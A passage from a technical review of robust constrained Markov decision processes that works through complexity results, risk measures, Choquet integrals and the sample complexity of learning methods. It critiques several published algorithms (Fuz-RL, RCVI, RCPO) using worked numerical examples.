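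$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\ \propto\ P^{o}(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\!\big(\gamma\,\pi(a\mid s)\,V(s')/\tau\big),$$

where $V$ is the value function of that worst-case model. With one objective, both conditions hold. Rectangularity isn't necessary for this approach: on any convex set, a quadratic penalty also makes the worst kernel unique if the penalty is large enough.

With several costs, each has its own $V$ and therefore its own $\bar P$. Suppose the nominal kernel leads to states $y$ and $z$ with probability $1/2$ each, the objective has a future cost of 1 in $y$ and 0 in $z$, and the constraint has a future cost of 0 in $y$ and 1 in $z$. If $\gamma\pi(a\mid s)/\tau=1$, the worst kernel for the objective leads to $y$ with probability 0.73, and the worst kernel for the constraint does so with probability 0.27. Each cost has a unique worst kernel, but when the two costs tie for the maximum, there are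 again two worst kernels. Making $\tau$ ten times larger brings the probabilities to 0.525 and 0.475, but only because both kernels are now close to the nominal one.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is also NP-hard with a small penalty, even though each constraint then has a unique worst-case kernel. In the 3-SAT construction, let the nominal kernel choose among the $M$ clause states with equal probability. If the adversary chooses one clause with certainty, it incurs a penalty of $\tau\log M$ for each action in the initial state. When the formula is unsatisfiable, some constraint exceeds its limit by a fixed amount, and if $\tau$ is small compared with $1/\log M$, the penalty is too small to offset the violation.

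Regularisation also weakens the safety guarantee. A policy that meets the penalised limit has a cost of at most $b_n$ plus the penalty for the true kernel, rather than at most $b_n$ for every kernel in the set. This is reasonable if small violations are acceptable when the environment is far from nominal.

### What a reduction to one objective would buy

If an RCMDP could be reduced to single-objective robust MDPs, much stronger algorithms would be available. Value iteration quickly finds approximate solutions to robust MDPs when the uncertainty sets are rectangular. Several papers from 2026 study exact solutions by robust policy iteration, which alternates between computing the current policy's worst-case values and choosing the best action in each state given those values.

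*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* shows that the method takes polynomial time for (s,a)-rectangular polytopes if the discount factor is fixed. Each round solves one linear programme to evaluate the policy and another for every state-action pair. The method is not strongly polynomial in general. In a strongly polynomial method, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the size of the model, not on how many digits its probabilities have.

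*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves a strongly polynomial time bound for uncertainty sets that limit the error in each transition probability separately, again at a fixed discount factor. An earlier paper had claimed polynomial time for these sets without a proof. The argument it pointed to would add an action for every corner of each uncertainty set, and a set can have exponentially many corners.

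*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri et al., 2026) extends the result to sets that limit the sum of the absolute errors. It also shows that, for any compact (s,a)-rectangular set, the number of rounds is at most of order $|S||A|\log(1-\gamma)/\log\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.9$ this is about 22 times the number of state-action pairs, up to a constant factor. Each round still requires evaluating a policy exactly, which can be difficult. With Euclidean balls, for example, comparing a value with a threshold is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, for which no polynomial-time method is known. This difficulty applies only to exact answers, and value iteration still gives good approximations.

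A strongly polynomial algorithm for every such model may not be found soon. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that finding one for its general model would settle the well-known open problem of whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm.

These algorithms apply directly to one kind of RCMDP, in which there is a single constraint and, for every policy, some kernel is worst for both the objective and that constraint. The worst kernel may differ between policies. In this case, the Lagrangian with one adversary equals the Lagrangian with separate adversaries, so minimising it for a given multiplier means solving an ordinary robust MDP.

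There is also no duality gap if the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, some policy is strictly safe and every state is a possible start. If the best multiplier is zero, some policy that minimises the Lagrangian is already safe. If it is positive, some minimiser has a constraint cost at or below the limit and some minimiser has one at or above it. The minimisers are exactly the policies that use only the best actions in each state, so one can change the first policy gradually into the second while every policy along the way remains a minimiser. The constraint cost varies continuously during this change, so it equals the limit for some policy along the way. That policy is safe, and its objective cost equals the dual value. With several constraints, a single path between two policies is no longer enough for the proof.

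This condition is plausible when the same factor raises both costs. If a more worn machine always produces less and is more dangerous, both costs rank the next states in the same order. With interval bounds on the transition probabilities, the worst distribution depends only on that order, so the two adversaries choose the same distribution. But the ranking has to hold for every policy, including one that runs a new machine recklessly and a worn one very carefully. The workshop example violates the condition because its two adversaries push $q$ in opposite directions.

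## Can robustness be built into the value function, so that an ordinary safe-learning method suffices?

When no single kernel is worst for every cost, one can still try to build the worst case into the value function. The value of a state is then a pessimistic average over what may happen next, and an existing CMDP algorithm uses these values as if the environment were known. Such averages can reproduce worst-case costs exactly, but choosing the policy remains as hard as before. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Fuz-RL*, where they claim to prove that a CMDP with such values is equivalent to an RCMDP, so that no min-max optimisation is needed. In their NeurIPS abstract, Wan and colleagues (2025) call the result a "tractable CMDP".

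### A pessimistic average is a worst case

Suppose a hazard cost is 0, 1, 3 or 8, each with probability $1/4$, so its mean is 3. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the mean over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, so at $\alpha=1/2$ it is $(3+8)/2=5.5$.

An adversary who may change the probabilities within limits arrives at the same number. Let $p_i$ be the original probabilities and $x_i$ the costs. Then

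$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_q\ \sum_i q_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{p_i}{\alpha},\quad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

At $\alpha=1/2$ the adversary can at most double each probability. Its best strategy is to give the highest-cost outcome as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to one.

| | Cost 0 | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 8 | Expected cost |
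|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Worst for $\alpha=0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Worst for $\alpha=0.4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 6.125 |
| Worst for $\alpha=0.25$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

The caps don't depend on the costs, which makes the duality useful for planning. Put CVaR over the next state into the Bellman equation of a fixed policy, in place of the expected future cost. The result is exactly the robust Bellman equation for the (s,a)-rectangular set

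$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\big\{p:\ p(s')\le P^{o}(s'\mid s,a)/\alpha\ \text{ for every } s'\big\},$$

where $P^{o}$ is the nominal kernel. This holds for every policy and every cost function. Sorting the next states by future cost does the adversary's work, with no optimisation routine.

Applying CVaR at each step can give a different result from applying it once to the whole run. Suppose there are two steps, each costing 0 or 1 on the toss of a fair coin, without discounting. At $\alpha=1/2$, CVaR at each step gives a total of 2, because the adversary doubles the probability of the bad outcome both times. CVaR of the total gives 1.5, because the adversary can at most double the probability of a complete run. If it makes the first bad outcome certain, it has to leave the second coin fair. The second version corresponds to an uncertainty set in which choices at different steps share a budget, so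 the set is not rectangular.

### Other risk measures, and distributions over models

CVaR is a distortion risk measure. Such a measure sorts outcomes from highest to lowest cost and replaces the total probability $u$ of the highest-cost outcomes with $h(u)$, where $h$ rises from 0 to 1. For CVaR, $h(u)=\min(u/\alpha,1)$. If $h$ is concave, the measure is coherent and, like CVaR, equals the maximum expected cost over a fixed convex set of distributions.

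James Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman brought these measures to safe reinforcement learning with a method called RAMU (Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty). Wan and colleagues use it as a baseline, with a distortion known as the Wang transform applied to both the objective and the constraint:

$$h(u)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)+\eta\big),\qquad \eta=0.75,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the example with four outcomes, the costs 8, 3, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.530, 0.243, 0.149 and 0.077, and the risk-adjusted cost is 5.12. This is milder than CVaR at $\alpha=1/2$, and no outcome loses all its weight.

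The outcomes can also be models. Suppose there are four equally likely candidate kernels, and the expected future cost from some state-action pair is 0, 1, 3 or 8, depending on which kernel is right. The weights then define a blend of the four kernels, and the risk-adjusted value is the value under the worst permitted blend. If the blend is chosen separately for each state-action pair, the permitted blends form an (s,a)-rectangular set, so this too is a robust MDP.

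But the blend depends on the ranking, and a constraint may rank the models differently. If the same four kernels give constraint costs of 8, 3, 1 and 0, the blend for the objective puts a weight of 0.530 on the fourth kernel, while the blend for the constraint puts that weight on the first. With a multiplier of 1, the two risk-adjusted costs add up to 10.24. Adding the costs first gives 8, 4, 4 and 8 for the four kernels, and the risk-adjusted value of this sum is only 7.09. A softer form of pessimism therefore has the same problem as a hard worst case, because a single adversary for the sum underestimates the total of the two separate risk-adjusted costs.

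### Robustness as a penalty

For some uncertainty sets the worst case has a closed form, the nominal cost plus a penalty. Suppose first that the transitions are known and that in each state the adversary may add a vector of errors, one per action, with Euclidean length at most $r$. Against action probabilities $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ the worst such vector points in the same direction as the probabilities, and it raises the expected cost of a step by exactly

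$$r\,\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_2 .$$

The penalty is $r$ for a deterministic policy and $r/\sqrt{|A|}$ for a uniform one, so it is lower for more random policies. Robustness to cost errors is thus equivalent to regularisation, which adds a penalty term to the objective. Weighted by the time spent in each state, the penalty is $r$ times the length of the occupancy vector $d(s,\cdot)$. This length is convex in the occupancies, so the constrained problem is still a convex programme, as it is for other uncertain costs with known transitions.

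Uncertain transitions also lead to a penalty, but a less convenient one. Let the adversary move up to $\delta$ of the probability at each state-action pair, which is a limit on total variation distance. It moves that probability from the next state with the lowest future cost to the one with the highest. If the cheapest state always has a nominal probability of at least $\delta$, solving the Bellman equation gives

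$$J_n(\pi)=J_n^{o}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_s V_n^{o}(s)-\min_s V_n^{o}(s)\Big),$$

where $J_n^{o}$ and $V_n^{o}$ are the policy's costs under the nominal kernel. (If the cheapest state is less likely than that, the formula is an upper bound.) At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.01$ the factor is 0.09, so a policy whose nominal values range from 2 to 7 has a worst-case cost 0.45 above nominal.

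The formula removes the inner maximisation completely, but each cost has its own highest-value and lowest-value states. If an algorithm penalises the spread of the combined value function, objective plus weighted constraint, the spreads of the objective and the constraint can cancel. The penalty is also a complicated function of the policy, because changing the action in one state changes the values of others. For uncertain transitions, regularisation therefore makes a policy quick to evaluate, but it does not make the best policy easy to find.

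Many penalties in deep reinforcement learning give only a bound. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study an adversary who leaves the environment alone but perturbs what the agent observes, by at most a fixed amount in each coordinate. They bound the return that a policy can lose by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

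times the average total variation distance between its normal and its perturbed action probabilities, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The inequality is correct, and it replaces an earlier one whose constant was wrong. But returns lie between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only if the average distance is below $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the perturbation must change the action probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

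Andam and colleagues derive similar bounds for two other regularisers. The same distance penalty appears in both, which they think explains why adding it to those methods improves robustness in practice. They also observe that a fixed regularisation weight is a fixed Lagrange multiplier for a limit on worst-case performance, and propose updating it during training. This is a sensible way to tune the weight, but the bound is still only an upper bound, so a limit imposed through it can exclude policies whose true worst case is acceptable.

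### Fuzzy measures and the Choquet integral

Wan and colleagues want a form of pessimism in which several disturbances together can count for more than the sum of their separate effects. They divide the uncertainty set at each state-action pair into $K$ levels by distance from the nominal kernel. A fuzzy measure $m$ assigns each set of levels a number between 0 and 1. The empty set gets 0, the set of all levels gets 1, and adding levels never lowers the number. Unlike with probabilities, the number for a union of disjoint sets need not equal the sum of their numbers.

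A general fuzzy measure on ten levels takes 1,022 free numbers, so Wan and colleagues use a family with one number $g_k$ per level, called its density, and a single interaction parameter $\theta>-1$. For sets $A$ and $B$ without common levels,

$$m(A\cup B)=m(A)+m(B)+\theta\,m(A)\,m(B).$$

Because the full set must get 1, the densities determine $\theta$ through the equation

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1+\theta g_k)=1+\theta .$$

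With three levels and densities of $1/7$ each, $\theta=7$, since $2^3=8$. A pair of levels then has measure $1/7+1/7+7/49=3/7$, which is more than the sum of the two densities, $2/7$.

The core of $m$ is the set of probability distributions $P$ with $P(A)\ge m(A)$ for every set $A$. In the example, each level must have probability at least $1/7$ and each pair at least $3/7$, so no level can have more than $4/7$. When $\theta\ge0$, $m$ is convex, and the Choquet integral, a weighted average whose weights depend on the ranking of the values, equals the lowest expected value over the core. This is the pessimistic value for a reward. For a cost, the pessimistic value is the highest expected value over the core, which is the Choquet integral for the dual measure $m'(A)=1-m(\text{all levels outside }A)$.

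To compute it, sort the levels from costliest to cheapest and give the first $k$ of them a total weight equal to their dual measure. Let the expected future cost be 2, 4 and 8 at the three levels. The costliest level alone has dual measure $1-3/7=4/7$, and the two costliest together have $1-1/7=6/7$. The weights are therefore $4/7$, $2/7$ and $1/7$, and

$$\tfrac47\cdot8+\tfrac27\cdot4+\tfrac17\cdot2=6.$$

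This lies between the plain average, 4.67, and the worst level, 8. No distribution in the core gives more than 6, because the first two weights are as large as the core allows. CVaR and the Wang transform are also integrals of this kind, with $m'(A)=h(P(A))$.

Wan and colleagues put the integral into the Bellman equation and show that each round of value iteration for a fixed policy shrinks errors by the factor $\gamma$. Their proof treats the integral of a difference as a difference of integrals, which is invalid because the weights change with the ranking. The result is still correct, because adding a constant to all values raises the integral by that constant, and raising any value never lowers the integral.

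### What the equivalence theorem assumes

The theorem takes a convex measure of this family and its dual, and requires that:

1. the core of $m$ lies inside the uncertainty set;
2. the kernel that is worst for the objective belongs to the core;
3. the kernel that is worst for the constraint belongs to the core.

Its conclusion is that optimising the Choquet-integrated objective subject to the Choquet-integrated limit is equivalent to the RCMDP. All the difficulty lies in the conditions. Given them, the proof is short, because the maximum over a smaller set that still contains the maximiser is the maximum over the whole set. The core consists of probability distributions, whereas the uncertainty set consists of kernels, so each distribution over kernels has to be read as the blended kernel it produces.

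The worst kernel depends on the policy, since the adversary sends a policy that is reckless in state $y$ to $y$ and one that is reckless in $z$ to $z$. The core of a single measure fixed in advance must therefore contain a worst kernel for every policy the optimiser compares, for both the objective and the constraint. Making the core equal to the whole uncertainty set guarantees this, but then the integral is the original worst case in different notation.

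The two environments in the delivery example, A and B, can serve as two levels. Delay is always worst in A and hazard is always worst in B, so the core must contain the distribution that assigns probability 1 to A and the one that assigns probability 1 to B. Therefore $m(\{A\})=m(\{B\})=0$, and the integral equals the maximum.

The appendix argues the other way. It gives each level a measure strictly between 0 and 1 and infers that the worst kernels get positive weight and so belong to the core. But if level A has positive measure, every distribution in the core must give A some probability, which excludes certainty of B. With positive densities, the integral is below the worst level's cost unless all levels have the same cost. The pessimism is then real but incomplete, and the policy can break the limit. With density $g$ on both environments, the integral of the hazard is $(1-g)(1+3p)$,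 and the solution has a true worst-case hazard of $2/(1-g)$:

| Density $g$ | $\theta$ | Probability of fast route | True worst delay | True worst hazard (limit 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.556 | 6.889 | 2.667 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.407 | 7.185 | 2.222 |
| 0.01 | 9,800 | 0.340 | 7.320 | 2.020 |
| RCMDP optimum | – | 0.333 | 7.333 | 2 |

The theorem also doesn't match the Bellman operator, because the theorem integrates the cost of a whole run once, while the operator integrates at every step. For the two coin tosses, CVaR gives 1.5 the first way and 2 the second.

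### What the published equations compute

In the implementation, a neural network reads the state and outputs the densities. The main text passes its output through a softmax, which makes the densities positive and makes them sum to one. That choice undoes the construction. Multiply out the equation for $\theta$:

$$1+\theta\sum_k g_k+\theta^2\sum_{j<k}g_jg_k+\dots=1+\theta .$$

If the densities sum to one, the first two terms on the left equal the right side. The remaining terms have a positive sum for any nonzero $\theta > -1$, so the only solution in that range is $\theta=0$. The measure is then an ordinary probability distribution, and its core has a single member. The Choquet integral is the weighted average $\sum_k g_kV_k$, where $V_k$ is the value at level $k$, so sorting the values has no effect. In the delivery example with equal densities, this gives the first row of the table,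 "always fast", which has twice the permitted hazard.

Wan and colleagues also clamp each density between 0.0001 and 0.9999. Clamping can raise the sum above one but never lowers it below one, so it can only make $\theta$ negative, the opposite of what the theorem requires. But with ten levels the sum exceeds one by less than 0.001, and no set's measure changes by more than that.

This analysis follows the equations as printed. The code may differ, because the proof in the appendix refers to a sigmoid. A sigmoid maps each density separately to a value between 0 and 1, so the sum can be anything from 0 to $K$. The integral that the theorem applies to rewards is then pessimistic only if the sum is below one. For example, ten densities near $1/2$ sum to 5 and give $\theta\approx-0.999$, and a negative $\theta$ makes the integral optimistic.

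The printed formulas for the integral also contain errors. For rewards, the weights are in the wrong order. With $\theta=7$ and rewards of 8, 4 and 2, the pessimistic value should be 3.43, but the formula gives 6, which is above the plain average. For costs, the weights don't sum to one, so if all three levels had a cost of 7, the formula would return 1 instead of 7. An index is probably wrong there, since replacing $m_{i+1}$ with $m_{i-1}$ gives the right weights.

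Even with correct formulas, two design choices weaken the link to a worst case. First, the levels are Gaussian perturbations of the state rather than kernels, with noise that grows from level to level. The value at each level is the mean over five random samples, so the worst perturbation within a level gets no extra weight. Second, the network learns its densities by minimising the squared difference between the integrated values and the returns observed in training. The best prediction under this loss is the average return in the training environment, so if the densities give lower values, training moves them back towards that average. Fuz-RL's mostly better scores in simulated control tasks may therefore come more from smoothing values over noisy states than from protection against a worst case.

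### When the integral is exact

Defining the measure on next states instead of on levels of disturbance can satisfy the theorem's conditions for every policy. Several common rectangular sets are cores of convex measures, including contamination sets, limits on each transition probability and limits on total variation distance. For these sets, the Choquet integral exactly equals the expected value under the adversary's best response. Euclidean balls are not cores of convex measures, because the conditions $P(A)\ge m(A)$ define a polytope.

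The workshop example is one of them. Its probability $q$ of reaching the workshop lies between $1/4$ and $3/4$. If each of the two next states has a density of $1/4$, then $\theta=8$, since $1/4+1/4+8/16=1$, and the core consists of exactly the distributions with $q$ between $1/4$ and $3/4$. The integral for workshop time puts a weight of $3/4$ on the workshop, and the integral for working time puts $3/4$ on work. All the conditions hold for every policy, and the Choquet version is the same problem as the RCMDP.

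It is still not a CMDP in the usual sense, because the two integrals use different kernels, and the duality gap remains. Wan and colleagues optimise the policy with an ordinary Lagrangian method, so their final problem is a max-min over the policy and the multiplier. The phrase "avoiding min-max optimisation" therefore applies only to the adversary.

Existing implementations also carry over assumptions from problems with one kernel. For example, Fuz-RL's policy update averages over the states visited in training, not those visited under each cost's worst kernel. Wan and colleagues also cap the multiplier at 0.2 for two of the three algorithms they extend. The cap's effect depends on the scale of rewards and costs, but in the delivery example, where the right multiplier is $2/3$, it would lead to "always fast" even with exact worst-case values.

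The 3-SAT construction rules out a better outer algorithm in general. Its adversary acts only in the initial state, where it picks one of $M$ clause states. Replacing that choice with a Choquet integral with equal densities and $\theta=10^M-1$, a number with only $M$ digits, puts a weight of more than 0.9 on the clause with the highest cost. At $\gamma=1/2$, if the formula is satisfiable, some stationary policy keeps every integrated cost at or below $2/3$, because the integral never exceeds the worst case. If it isn't, every stationary policy has a constraint whose worst-case cost is at least $3/4$, so the integrated cost is above $0.9\times3/4=0.675$, which exceeds the $2/3$ limit. Deciding whether the Choquet-integrated problem has a safe stationary policy is therefore itself NP-hard, even though its measure is convex, fixed beforehand and from the family that Wan and colleagues use.

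These sets reduce the computation needed for the inner step, which evaluates a policy. An algorithm sorts the next states once per cost and per round, then takes a weighted sum for each state-action pair, whereas a general polytope would need a linear programme each time. Sampled levels need even less computation. With ten levels and five samples each, a state needs 50 evaluations of the value network and a sort of ten numbers. Any method that needs worst-case costs, including the epigraph and single-maximum methods, can use this evaluator. An ordinary CMDP solver can use it without losing the optimum if one kernel is worst for every cost under every policy.

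## What can be guaranteed when the environment must be learned from data?

All the methods described so far need the nominal transition probabilities, which designers often have to estimate from data. An algorithm's sample complexity, the number of observed transitions it needs to learn the model well enough, then matters as well as its computational complexity, the number of steps it takes once it has the model. A method can need few samples and still rely on an optimisation problem that no known algorithm solves in polynomial time. Most of the theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses.

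### Few samples can leave a hard problem

Suppose the learner has estimates $\hat J_n(\pi)$ that are within $\varepsilon$ of the true worst-case costs for every policy at once. Let $\hat\pi$ minimise $\hat J_0$ subject to the slightly looser limits $\hat J_n\le b_n+\varepsilon$. The best policy of the RCMDP, $\pi^*$, meets these limits, so

$$J_0(\hat\pi)\le\hat J_0(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon\le\hat J_0(\pi^*)+\varepsilon\le J_0(\pi^*)+2\varepsilon,\qquad J_n(\hat\pi)\le b_n+2\varepsilon.$$

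The number of samples depends only on how quickly the estimates become accurate. The argument does not include a method for finding $\hat\pi$, and finding it is NP-hard in the 3-SAT construction, even though the designer there needs no samples.

Ordinary CMDPs don't have this problem, because a linear programme finds $\hat\pi$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, 2022) proves that if small violations are acceptable, a CMDP needs as many samples as an MDP without limits, which is on the order of $|S||A|/\big((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2\big)$ apart from logarithmic factors. If no violations are allowed, it needs on the order of $|S||A|/\big((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2\big)$, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which some policy stays within the limits. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\zeta=0.5$, the second bound is 400 times the first.

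*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) assumes access to an optimiser, but this can be any solver for unconstrained MDPs, and fast ones exist. The corresponding step for an RCMDP is to minimise a Lagrangian in which the objective and the constraints each have their own worst case, which is itself NP-hard.

### Estimating a worst case from ordinary data

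A learner can estimate the cost of a policy in the nominal environment by running it and averaging the results. It can't do this for the worst case, because the data never come from the worst kernel. Wang and colleagues get around this for contamination sets, where the adversary controls only a fraction $R$ of each transition. The data supply the rest, and the learner calculates the adversary's part from its current estimates. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$, it updates

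$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)V(s')+\gamma R\max_x V(x)-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the policy's actions.

In the example of the machine that can break down, let $\gamma=1/2$ and $R=1/5$, and let the machine go to the workshop with probability $5/8$. Its worst-case hazard is 1 from work, 0.6 from the workshop and 2 once broken. If the next observed state is the workshop, the bracket without its last term is $0.5+0.5(0.8\times0.6+0.2\times2)=0.94$. If the machine stays at work, it is 1.1. The probability-weighted average of these two values is exactly 1, the worst-case hazard from work, so the estimate accounts for breakdowns even though the data contain none.

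The learner needs to know the value of the broken state. Under the nominal kernel, a run that starts at work never reaches that state, so the learner never updates its initial guess of the value. If the guess is 0, the estimated hazard settles at 0.8 instead of 1. Training therefore has to include runs that start in the broken state, or the designer has to supply its value.

Wang and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth function, $\frac1\sigma\log\sum_x e^{\sigma V(x)}$, because their convergence proof needs gradients without jumps. This function exceeds the maximum by at most $\log|S|/\sigma$, which raises the estimated worst-case cost by at most

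$$\frac{\gamma R\log|S|}{\sigma(1-\gamma)}.$$

With 100 states, $\gamma=0.9$ and $R=0.1$, an error below 0.01 requires a $\sigma$ of about 415. The error is on the safe side, but a large $\sigma$ makes the function bend sharply, which requires smaller steps. The paper's rate treats $\sigma$ as a constant.

With contamination sets, the worst case is linear in the nominal probabilities, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of it. Other sets don't have this property. Suppose the next state has a future cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adversary may move 0.2 of the probability. The worst-case mean is 0.7. A learner that applies the adversary to a single observation gets 0.2 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which averages 0.6, an underestimate of 0.1. To reduce this bias, it needs a batch of observations for each state and action. With ten, the bias falls to about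 0.001.

The choice of uncertainty set also affects how many samples are needed. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, without cost constraints, a robust MDP with total variation sets always needs fewer samples than a standard MDP. It can need far more with sets based on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which weights each squared change in probability by the inverse of the nominal probability.

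Wang and colleagues' method needs on the order of $1/e^2$ samples to estimate one policy's worst-case cost to accuracy $e$. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, its policy search takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations, each requiring $e$ to be of order $\varepsilon^2$, so the total is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^8$ samples. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the number of samples by 256. The method doesn't assume that a hard optimisation problem can be solved, but it guarantees only a stationary point of the Lagrangian. The constraint violation is at most $2\varepsilon$ if the Lagrange multiplier ends below its cap.

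### Sample bounds with and without an optimiser

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, estimate that the epigraph method and the single-maximum method of Ganguly and colleagues would also need at least $1/\varepsilon^8$ samples, because both re-evaluate worst-case costs in every iteration. A 2024 workshop paper by Ghosh on distributionally robust constrained MDPs reduces this to order $1/\varepsilon^2$, but Ganguly and Ghosh point out that it does so by assuming access to a policy-optimisation oracle. This oracle returns the best policy for the estimated model, which for RCMDPs in general would require solving the NP-hard part of the problem.

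Ganguly and Ghosh try to remove the oracle by giving the policy a memory. They consider undiscounted runs of $H$ steps, and first show that memory can help even with a rectangular set. In a version of their example with costs, a run passes through either $y$, which has an objective cost of 1, or $z$, which has a constraint cost of 1. The probability of each lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Both lead to $w$, where action $a$ has a constraint cost of 1 and action $b$ has an objective cost of 1. The limit on the constraint cost is 1. An agent that remembers its path can play $a$ after $y$ and $b$ after $z$, so both totals are always 1. (The published proof mistakenly swaps the two actions.) An agent without memory can play $a$ with probability at most 0.4, so its worst-case objective cost is at least 1.2.

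Their algorithm, robust constrained value iteration (RCVI), adds one number to the state, the part of the constraint allowance that is still unspent. It then works as follows:

1. For each state and action, draw $N$ next states from the simulator and estimate the nominal probabilities.
2. Starting from the last step and going backwards, compute each action's worst-case objective and constraint costs for every state and every remaining allowance.
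3. In each of these cases, choose the action probabilities with the lowest objective cost whose expected constraint cost fits the remaining allowance, up to a small tolerance. If no action fits, minimise the objective cost alone.

The third step is a linear programme with one constraint, so RCVI needs no oracle. For total variation sets, Ganguly and Ghosh state that the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and of the limit after a number of samples of order

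$$\frac{|S||A|H^5}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon multiplies this by 32. For ten states, two actions, $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is $2\times10^8$. The count also seems to leave out a factor of $H$, because the pseudocode draws fresh samples at every step. For $\chi^2$ sets of radius $\rho$ the bound has an extra factor of $1+\rho$. For Kullback–Leibler sets it has $H^4$ instead of $H^5$ but grows with the inverse square of both the radius and the smallest positive nominal probability. There the theorem squares $|S|$ and $|A|$, while the text below it does not.

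Tracking the remaining allowance increases computing time but not the number of samples. At the paper's spacing of $\varepsilon/H$, the example needs 2,000 allowance levels and therefore 200,000 small linear programmes. (The paper gives $2H/\varepsilon$ levels, but this spacing requires $2H^2/\varepsilon$.) With two constraints, there would be 4 million combinations of allowances for each state and step. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of constraints, so the method doesn't contradict the 3-SAT result, which uses one constraint per clause.

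However, RCVI solves a different problem from an RCMDP, which limits the expected total cost from the start. RCVI instead applies the remaining allowance separately in every state a run can reach. Suppose a road is icy with probability at most $1/2$ and dry otherwise. Driving slowly has a hazard of 2 on ice and 0 on a dry road, and driving fast adds 1 to either. With a limit of 1, always driving slowly is safe, since its worst-case expected hazard is exactly 1. But on ice both actions exceed the allowance of 1, so RCVI ignores the limit and drives fast, for a hazard of 3. It also drives fast on the dry road, where the hazard of 1 is within the limit. The worst-case expected hazard is then 2, twice the limit, and more data doesn't reduce it.

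This contradicts the theorem as stated. Ganguly and Ghosh argue that runs rarely reach states where no action meets the limit, but here the driver's actions have no effect on whether the road is icy. The rule can also be too strict. If slow driving on ice had a hazard of 1 and fast driving 2, with a limit of 1.5, always driving fast would be safe. RCVI would drive fast on ice only half the time, because it can't use the allowance left over from dry days. The sample bound is therefore convincing only when the limit is meant to hold from every state onwards and some action can always meet it.

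### Small steps in large state spaces

A table of allowances is out of the question when the state is a camera image or the position of a robot arm. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, therefore aim for a guarantee on each update instead of on the final policy. Their robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) rests on a comparison of two policies. Let $P'$ be the worst kernel for the new policy $\pi'$. Since the old policy's worst-case cost is at least its cost under $P'$,

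$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ \le\ J_{P'}(\pi')-J_{P'}(\pi).$$

The right side compares two policies in one environment. A standard result bounds it by the change predicted from the old policy's action values, plus a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies.

$P'$ depends on the policy the algorithm has yet to choose, so RCPO uses the current policy's worst kernel instead, on the grounds that a small change of policy changes the worst-case cost only slightly. Each update first searches near the current policy for one with a lower worst-case objective cost, then projects the result onto the policies that meet the limit under every kernel. An earlier method, constrained policy optimisation, handles the objective and the limit in one problem, which may have no solution if the current policy is unsafe.

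Sun and colleagues claim a bound for every update on the change in the worst-case objective and on the constraint violation under any kernel in the set. This is useful when an unsafe policy during training could damage equipment. But the bound limits violations without ruling them out, and bounds of this type are loose for long horizons. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a divergence of 0.01 in every state, the penalty term in the bound is about 1,400 times the largest change in expected cost from switching actions once. If that change is 0.1, the penalty is 140, although no total cost can exceed 100. A sequence of small, controlled steps can also end at a poor local minimum.

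RCPO assumes that the worst kernels for the objective and the constraint are known. With finitely many states and a rectangular set, gradient steps on the transition probabilities can find them. For large state spaces, Sun and colleagues search a family of kernels formed by multiplying each nominal probability by an exponential weight and rescaling. A kernel outside this family may be worse, and then the method underestimates the hazard. Reweighting also can't give positive probability to a state that the nominal kernel never reaches, such as the machine's broken state.

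### Learning against another agent

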